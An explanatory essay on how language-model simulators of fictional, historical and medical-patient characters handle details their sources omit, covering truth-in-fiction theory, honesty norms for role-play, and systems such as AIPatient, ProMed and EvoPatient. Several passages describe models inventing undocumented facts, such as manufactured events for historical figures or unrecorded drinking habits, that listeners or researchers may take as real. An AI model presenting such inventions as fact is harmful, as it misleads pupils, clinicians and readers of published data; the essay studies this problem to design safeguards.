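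A claim is true in a story if, among the possible worlds where the story is known fact, some world where the claim holds is more like the real world than every world where it fails.

Doyle never says that Watson has two kidneys, but it is true in the stories that he does, because a world in which Watson has the usual organs departs less from reality than one in which he doesn't. Closeness to reality doesn't settle a name in the same way. If the stories never mentioned Phelps, a world where Watson's schoolfriend was called Percy would be no closer to reality than one where he was called Tom. It would be true in the stories that the friend had a name, but not that he had any particular one. Lewis makes this point about Inspector Lestrade's blood type. The question of what it is has no answer, because his blood type differs between worlds that fit the stories equally well.

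Lewis also saw a problem with measuring everything against the real world. In one Holmes story a snake climbs a rope, and a critic had argued that a real snake of that species couldn't do it. On the first rule, Holmes may therefore have got the case wrong. Lewis offered a second rule, which measures closeness to the world as the author's community generally believed it to be.

The choice between the rules matters for a language model because it can draw on far more science than most authors knew. In *Dracula*, four men give Lucy blood, but doctors discovered blood groups only a few years after the book appeared in 1897. Under the first rule, mismatched blood could have endangered her, while under the second the transfusions carry no such risk. The second rule also fits the limits of Dr. Seward's knowledge, since he couldn't have heard of blood groups.

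Marie-Laure Ryan proposed a similar idea, the principle of minimal departure, in *Fiction, Non-Factuals, and the Principle of Minimal Departure* (1980). Under this principle, readers imagine the world of a story as being as much like their own as the text allows. Genre can matter too. Lewis notes that a dragon in a new story may breathe fire even though the author never mentions it, because dragons in other stories do.

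Together with a knowledge boundary, these rules sort the questions that a reader might put to Dr. Seward late in the novel:

| Question | What settles it | Fitting reply |
|---|---|---|
| Is Whitby on the coast? | Real geography, which the novel keeps | Yes |
| Does a vampire have a reflection? | The novel, which overrides reality | No |
| What was your mother's first name? | Nothing, except that she had one | A name that suits the period |
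| What did Lucy write in a diary you haven't read? | The novel, but Seward can't know | He doesn't know |

Only the mother's name calls for improvisation. The rules exclude names that no Victorian woman had, but they allow both Margaret and Ellen, so the model has to pick one and keep using it.

Minimal departure favors ordinary details, so applying it to every patient in a large group would bring back the problem of the missing fainting spells.

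### When an invention becomes a false claim

If a simulated Dr. Seward says that his mother was called Margaret, the reply isn't false, because there is no fact about her name for it to contradict. But a student who writes in an essay that Bram Stoker gave her that name is stating a falsehood. With a character invented from scratch, even this risk is small. In *Crafting Customisable Characters with LLMs*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024) start from a few chosen features, such as astronaut, athletic, outgoing and good at painting, and GPT-4 fills in the rest before any conversation begins. One result is Zephyr Orion, aged 28, with a younger sister called Luna who also hopes to go into space. Zephyr exists only in the profile, so a claim about the character can be wrong only if it contradicts what GPT-4 wrote.

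A historical person had a particular mother and particular friends, whether or not any document records them. An invented name for Beethoven's childhood friend is therefore very probably false, even if no historian could disprove it. Character-LLM shows how much invention such a character can involve. GPT-3.5 wrote about 2,200 scenes for Martin Luther King from his Wikipedia page. They total more than a million words, which is more than any encyclopedia article contains, and Shao and colleagues acknowledge that the scenes have "manufactured details". A model trained on them describes documented and manufactured events with the same confidence, so a listener can't tell that Beethoven's harsh father comes from the historical record while other details were invented.

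Inventing details about a living person can also harm them. Tang and colleagues intend ReverieMem only for virtual characters and discourage using it to simulate real, identifiable individuals. Shao and colleagues chose historical and imaginary figures to avoid privacy problems, and warn that others could train character models on private data. Refusal doesn't entirely remove the problem. If a simulated senator answers a question about a past illness with "I'd rather not discuss that", users learn no medical details but may still infer that the senator has something to hide.

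Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its model Claude to behave, distinguishes sincere assertions from performative ones. A sincere assertion is a genuine first-person claim that something is true. A performative assertion is a statement that both speakers know is not a direct expression of the speaker's own views. According to the document, "honesty norms apply to sincere assertions and are not violated by performative assertions". If a user asks Claude to play a role, Claude may therefore say false things in that role without being dishonest.

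The document allows businesses that build products on Claude to give it a different name and personality, but not to have it claim to be human when someone directly and sincerely asks, or provide false information that could deceive the user.

Whether an invented detail counts as performance or as false information depends on what both speakers know. A novelist who interviews a simulated Beethoven for ideas takes everything he says as performance. A pupil who interviews the same character for a history project also knows that it isn't Beethoven, but may reasonably take his account of his mother as information. If the model invents that she was a seamstress, nothing warns the pupil that this is made up. If a company sells the character as a history teacher, the detail looks much more like false information that could deceive the user. In *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, the blogger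 Zvi Mowshowitz treats honesty as a firm rule with rare exceptions, but he also excuses false statements where people have agreed to allow them, as in the board game Diplomacy, or where someone is explicitly playing a character. The pupil has agreed to talk to a character, but hasn't agreed to be told false facts about Beethoven's life.

OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the company's "formal framework for model behavior". Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, say that it covers "default behaviors around honesty, factuality, personality, style". A default normally holds until an instruction changes it, so a request to play a character would presumably change which statements are acceptable. Anthropic's wording has a similar effect because it excludes performance from the honesty norms from the start.

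Neither approach does much to help people who read the answers later. A transcript can reach readers who never agreed to any pretense, and researchers sometimes report simulated answers as data. If a hospital asks 500 simulated patients about their diet and publishes the share who eat vegetables every day, it is making a sincere claim about real patients based on performed answers. The absence of the racial gap from Keough's simulated depression scores could have become a false finding in this way without any model breaking a rule about honesty.

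Readers who see data labeled as simulated know to be careful, but they can't tell from the label which answers came from the profiles and which the model made up.

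## How can a simulator invent details without losing control of the case?

Designers who let a simulated patient invent details need to know which ones it invented, and a transcript doesn't show this. The simplest solution is to generate the details before the interview, while someone can still read and correct them.

### Filling gaps before the interview

Kyung and colleagues let a model invent only part of each emergency patient's profile. Gemini 2.5 Flash first extracted the patient's details from the discharge summary and wrote "Not recorded" for any item the summary lacked. In a later step, Gemini had to replace this phrase with a realistic entry in up to eight fields: occupation, living situation, children, exercise, tobacco, alcohol, illicit drugs and sexual history. It also filled the blanks that anonymization had left in these fields, but it could not change valid entries. It did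 not fill in missing allergies, past illnesses or symptoms.

Hospitals record these details inconsistently because they matter more for some patients than others. Kyung and colleagues reasoned that filling them in makes patients more realistic "without typically affecting critical outcomes". This is usually true of occupation, since a doctor can diagnose a stroke without knowing whether the patient used to teach or drive a bus.

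Alcohol is a harder case. Suppose a patient has a fatty liver, the record doesn't mention drinking, and the model fills in "drinks socially". A doctor would then look for a metabolic cause, such as obesity or diabetes. If the real patient drank heavily, the doctor would miss the cause and fail to give the most important advice, which is to stop drinking.

None of PatientSim's patients came to the hospital for liver disease, but the same problem affects the conditions they did have. Smoking raises the risk of heart attack and stroke, and Gemini filled in missing tobacco use for patients with those conditions. It wasn't given the diagnosis at this step, but it had the symptoms and medical history, so it may have made some heart attack patients smokers because that is typical. Sexual history is a clearer example. Kyung and colleagues included it, on doctors' advice, only for patients with urinary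 tract infections, presumably because sex can trigger them. Gemini therefore invented sexual histories only for patients whose illness made them relevant.

The researchers removed profiles that fit their diagnosis poorly before the filling step, so that check didn't cover the invented entries. The template for the completed profile also doesn't label which entries came from Gemini and which came from the hospital. When a patient later repeats an invented drinking habit, the accuracy score counts it as a fact from the record. Zhu and colleagues avoid this in TeleMedBench by marking synthetic details.

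Filling a field in advance seems to keep answers stable. When Gemini reconstructed each profile from the finished interview, the social history entries matched the originals best, averaging 3.60 to 3.82 out of 4 across the eight patient models. But the interviews covered only 44% to 61% of social history, so an author who checked every filled entry by hand would spend much of that time on details no doctor asked about. The patients also kept inventing details outside these fields.

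### Revising the script after students have used it

Holderried and colleagues in Tübingen used their students' questions to find out which gaps in Mr. Wunderlich's script mattered. They reviewed 302 exchanges in which the script covered the question only partly or not at all, and classified all but one.

| What the script needed | Exchanges | Share |
|---|---|---|
| More detail in an existing entry | 86 | 28.6% |
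| A new entry | 60 | 19.9% |
| No change: medically relevant, but not to this case | 141 | 46.8% |
| No change: not medically relevant | 14 | 4.7% |

The paper names 16 topics for the 146 exchanges that required a change, or about nine exchanges per topic. Ten were existing entries that needed more detail, including vomiting, stress, stool, earlier tests and what Mr. Wunderlich had tried for relief. These ten also included bedding and nightclothes, which doctors ask about because a patient with night sweats may have to change them. The other six were new entries for diet, sport, pain, travel abroad, urine and possible autoimmune diseases. Medical students learn to take a history from similar checklists, so their questions overlap, and a few additions can answer many future questions.

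The work is slow, though, because a researcher had to read every exchange for this single case, and the first students still talked to the patient before its script was revised. The study did not test the revised script. In the group's later study with GPT-4, far fewer questions fell outside the script, but the revision may not be the only reason. About half of the questions in the table required no change to the script, so the patient would still have to improvise or refuse when a student asked them.

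### Checking answers during the interview

Software can also control what the patient says as it answers. *Simulated patient systems are intelligent when powered by large language model-based AI* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes AIPatient, which stores the records of 1,500 hospital admissions as a knowledge graph, a network in which each fact is a named link between two items. For example, one link connects an admission to "chest pain", and another connects the chest pain to its duration. Symptoms the patient denies have their own type of link.

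Six components, each a language model with its own prompt, work on a question such as "Do you have fevers?"

1. The first chooses which kinds of links to search.
2. The second restates the question more generally, as "What symptoms does the patient have?"
3. The third writes a database query.
4. The fourth checks whether the result answers the question. If it doesn't, this component rewords the question and the search runs again. After three failures, the patient replies "I don't know".
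5. The fifth puts a successful result into the patient's own words. Its prompt forbids it to fabricate symptoms or medical history.
6. The sixth updates a summary of the conversation.

With GPT-4 Turbo, the full AIPatient system answered 94.15% of test questions correctly, compared with 68.94% for the same model without the graph and the components. The largest gain was in family and social history, from 13.33% to 85.56%. Researchers wrote the questions from details found in the records, so these figures measure how well AIPatient finds recorded answers, not how it handles gaps.

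A failed search can make the simulated patient deny knowing facts that are in its record. When the query-writing component had no worked examples, accuracy on medical history was 26% to 31%, compared with 53% for the model without the graph.

The example queries in the paper also treat missing symptoms inconsistently. If the record doesn't mention seizures, the query for "Does the patient have seizures?" returns "don't know". If the record doesn't mention fever, the query for "How long has the patient had fevers?" returns "does not have fevers". A student could therefore hear a refusal or a denial about the same unrecorded symptom, depending on how they worded the question.

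Each question cost about $0.07 and took 9.4 seconds with GPT-4 Turbo, so an interview of 30 questions cost $2.10 and involved almost five minutes of waiting. A newer model may be cheaper and faster, but each check still requires another call to a model. Twenty medical students who tried AIPatient generally liked it, though some noticed that it responded poorly to non-standard questions, as expected of a patient that can only report what is in the graph.

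In *ProMed*, Ding, Huang and colleagues (2025) check the simulated patient's finished reply instead of the search. They built several simulated patients, including one with a random personality, to train doctor models to ask better questions. The default patient answers from a list of atomic facts and says "I don't know" when the list has no answer. Another version adds a fact-checker, which rejects any reply that doesn't address the question or that the facts don't support. The patient is told what was wrong and tries again until a reply passes.

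Another language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, judged 500 replies from each patient.

| Patient | Relevant replies | Factual replies |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, default | 95.6% | 92.4% |
| Qwen3-32B with fact-checker | 94.4% | 97.2% |
| Qwen3-32B with personality | 95.2% | 94.4% |
| GPT-5, default | 96.4% | 96.8% |

The fact-checked patient gave about 24 fewer unsupported replies than the default one and about six more irrelevant ones. The increase in irrelevant replies is odd because the fact-checker also tests for relevance, but a difference of six could easily be chance. GPT-5 was almost as factual without a fact-checker, so a better model can prevent many of the same unsupported replies.

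The doctor model did modestly better with the fact-checked patient. It answered 59.1% of questions from an English-language medical exam correctly with that patient and 56.2% with the default one. On a Chinese exam, the figures were 45.2% and 44.4%.

Both systems enforce refusal because the record doesn't support invented details. To let the patient improvise, a designer would have to change the checker to reject only details that contradict the record.

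The rules in *LLMs Can Simulate Standardized Patients via Agent Coevolution* (Du, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) come close to this but conflict with each other. In the paper's system, EvoPatient, a simulated patient improves by practicing with doctor models. The prompt for comparing two of the patient's answers requires support from the record "unless the information does not contain the answer", which on its own would exempt answers about missing details. But under the same prompt, the patient must not answer if the record lacks the information. A judge that followed the first instruction could accept Mr. Wunderlich's remark about not traveling, while one that followed the second would reject it.

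### Why the same question gets different answers

A checker that accepts anything the record doesn't contradict would let a patient have a dog in one interview and a cat in the next. This happens because a language model's software usually picks each word at random, in proportion to the probabilities the model has calculated. A setting called temperature controls how strongly it favors the likeliest options:

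new probability of option i = pᵢ^(1/T) ÷ Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

Here pᵢ is the model's original probability for an option and T is the temperature. Kyung and colleagues set T to 0.7 for their patients, while AIPatient and EvoPatient used 1. The table applies the formula to an invented example in which a student asks about pets. The example treats each answer as a single choice, although a real model chooses word by word.

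| | T = 1 | T = 0.7 | T close to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dog | 60% | 69% | 100% |
| A cat | 30% | 26% | 0% |
| No pets | 10% | 5% | 0% |
| Chance that two students hear different answers | 54% | 46% | 0% |

Setting a very low temperature isn't enough to keep invented details consistent between students, because it guarantees the same answer only if everything before it is also the same. Two students rarely use the same words in the same order, and "Is there anyone at home with you, or any animals?" may lead to a different answer from "Any pets?" If every patient in a large collection had a similar profile, a low temperature would also give nearly all of them the same pet, such as a dog.

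The wording of a question can affect even answers that are in the record. Yu and colleagues rephrased each test question three times. The rephrasing did not significantly affect accuracy overall, but it did for questions about medical history.

A simulated patient can also contradict itself within one interview, because an invented detail exists only in the transcript. Kyung and colleagues instructed their models to stay consistent with earlier answers, but the smaller models still gave contradictory answers more often than the larger ones, perhaps because they handle long texts less well.

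Some systems shorten the transcript to save space, which creates another risk. AIPatient works from a summary of the conversation, written by a component instructed to be very brief. AIPatient shouldn't invent a dog, but if a simulator that improvises relied on such a summary, a passing mention of the dog could be left out, and the model might later say that the patient has no pets.

### Storing what the model invents

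A simulator can treat an invented detail as part of the profile from then on. For example, one of Shi and colleagues' simulated psychiatric patients gave conflicting answers about past therapy in different sessions. If the software had saved the first answer, the patient could have repeated it in later sessions.

A system that saves inventions could work as follows:

1. The software looks for an answer in the profile, then in a list of details it has already invented for this patient.
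2. If it finds nothing, the model drafts an answer. A checker rejects the draft if it conflicts with the profile or the list.
3. Another model splits the accepted reply into atomic facts, such as "has a dog" and "the dog is called Bruno". The software adds them to the list, labeled as invented, along with the question that led to them.
4. The next interview with this patient begins with the list already loaded.

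The list has to include denials. If Mr. Wunderlich has told one student that he hasn't traveled, he shouldn't tell another about a trip to Spain.

Saving the details is the least reliable step. When Kyung and colleagues tested Gemini, it missed about one in seven sentences with new details, and any detail it missed would not be added to the list. Retrieving a saved detail can also fail, because the software has to match a question like "Any animals at home?" to the detail about the dog.

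EvoPatient, by Du and colleagues, has a similar library with a different purpose. When one of the simulated patient's answers passes a quality check, the system stores it with the question and the relevant part of the record. The patient later retrieves answers to similar questions as examples of how to reply, even when it is playing someone else. In one experiment, the researchers built the library from cases of one cancer of the nose and throat and then used it for other diseases. Sharing examples between patients is useful for teaching a style of speech, but a list of invented facts must belong to one patient, or details invented for one could appear in another's case. EvoPatient also deletes a stored example that has been followed by poor answers, and a list of inventions would need the same option for details that mislead students.

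Saving an invention also gives the first student a lot of influence. If that student asks, "You don't drink much, do you?" and the patient agrees, every later student will meet a patient who drinks little. The case author should therefore review the list between sessions, delete poor entries and move good ones into the script. This would make the Tübingen group's one-time revision a routine task, with much less to read each time.

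For an exam or a test of doctor models, everyone should meet the same patient, so the list should carry over from one interview to the next. For practice, the software could start a new list with each student, so the patient would stay consistent within an interview but could differ between students.

To measure consistency, a researcher could ask about the same missing detail in many separate interviews and calculate how often two answers agree. In the pet example, two answers would agree 46% of the time at a temperature of 1 without a list, and every time with a list that worked perfectly. Asking twice in the same interview would measure how often the character contradicts itself.

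### Sorting questions by consequence

If an invented detail is harmful, saving it only makes the patient consistently misleading, so the simulator also needs a rule for which details it may invent. One possible rule is to invent a detail only if a different answer wouldn't change what a competent doctor concludes or does next. This rule combines ideas from the designs above and is untested. Mr. Wunderlich's case shows how it would work.

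| Student's question | Could the answer change the diagnosis or treatment? | What the simulator does |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you have a pet, and what is it called?" | Very unlikely | Invents a dog called Bruno and saves both details |
| "How much alcohol do you drink?" | Yes, because he has a fatty liver | Uses the completed entry, beer once or twice a week |
| "Have your stools been unusually pale?" | Yes | Says he hasn't noticed, and sends the question to the case author |

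A simulator can safely invent a pet's name in almost any case, but not the kind of pet. If the patient had pneumonia, a parrot would matter, because parrots can transmit a lung infection. So the same question can belong in a different row for another patient.

Mr. Wunderlich's script specifies how much he drinks. If a model had filled in that detail, the script's author would need to confirm it before any student met him. For a patient with a sprained ankle, the author could usually accept the model's answer about drinking without review.

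Pale stools would suggest a blocked bile duct, and together with Mr. Wunderlich's weight loss and signs of new diabetes, they would make a doctor worry about pancreatic cancer. The simulator would change the case if it invented a "yes" and give false reassurance if it invented a "no". "I haven't noticed" is believable because many people don't look, but it wouldn't be if the student asked whether he had vomited blood. For a symptom like that, the software could show a message outside the role that the case doesn't specify it, and the case's author could add an answer before the next session.

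Whoever sorts the questions will make mistakes, and some are worse than others. Let p be the probability that a detail matters, h the harm of inventing one that does, and c the cost of refusing to give one that doesn't. Inventing has an expected cost of p × h, and refusing has an expected cost of (1 − p) × c. Inventing is the better choice only if:

p < c ÷ (c + h)

If a harmful invention is 20 times as bad as a needless refusal, the simulator should invent a detail only when the chance that it matters is below 1 in 21, or about 5%.

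A model could help estimate which details matter. To reward doctor models for useful questions, Ding and colleagues calculate how much each recorded fact helps a model find the right answer. They add the facts in a random order and measure how much each one raises the logarithm of the right answer's probability. They repeat this in other orders and take the average, which game theorists call the Shapley value. If a fact raises the probability from 40% to 60% in one order and from 70% to 75% in another, the two gains are 0.41 and 0.07, for an average of 0.24.

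The averaging is necessary because symptoms often matter in combination. Ding and colleagues give the example of appendicitis, which doctors diagnose from several signs together, so testing one sign in isolation can underestimate its importance. Similarly, Mr. Wunderlich's pale stools are most alarming alongside his weight loss.

To apply this to gaps, a designer could give a doctor model the case with pale stools and again with normal ones, vary the other facts included, and measure how far the diagnosis shifts. Each question takes many runs, so the method would suit a list of likely questions that the author sorts in advance better than a live interview. It would also depend on the model's medical knowledge. A model without the information that parrots can transmit a lung infection would rate a pet parrot as harmless even for a patient with pneumonia.
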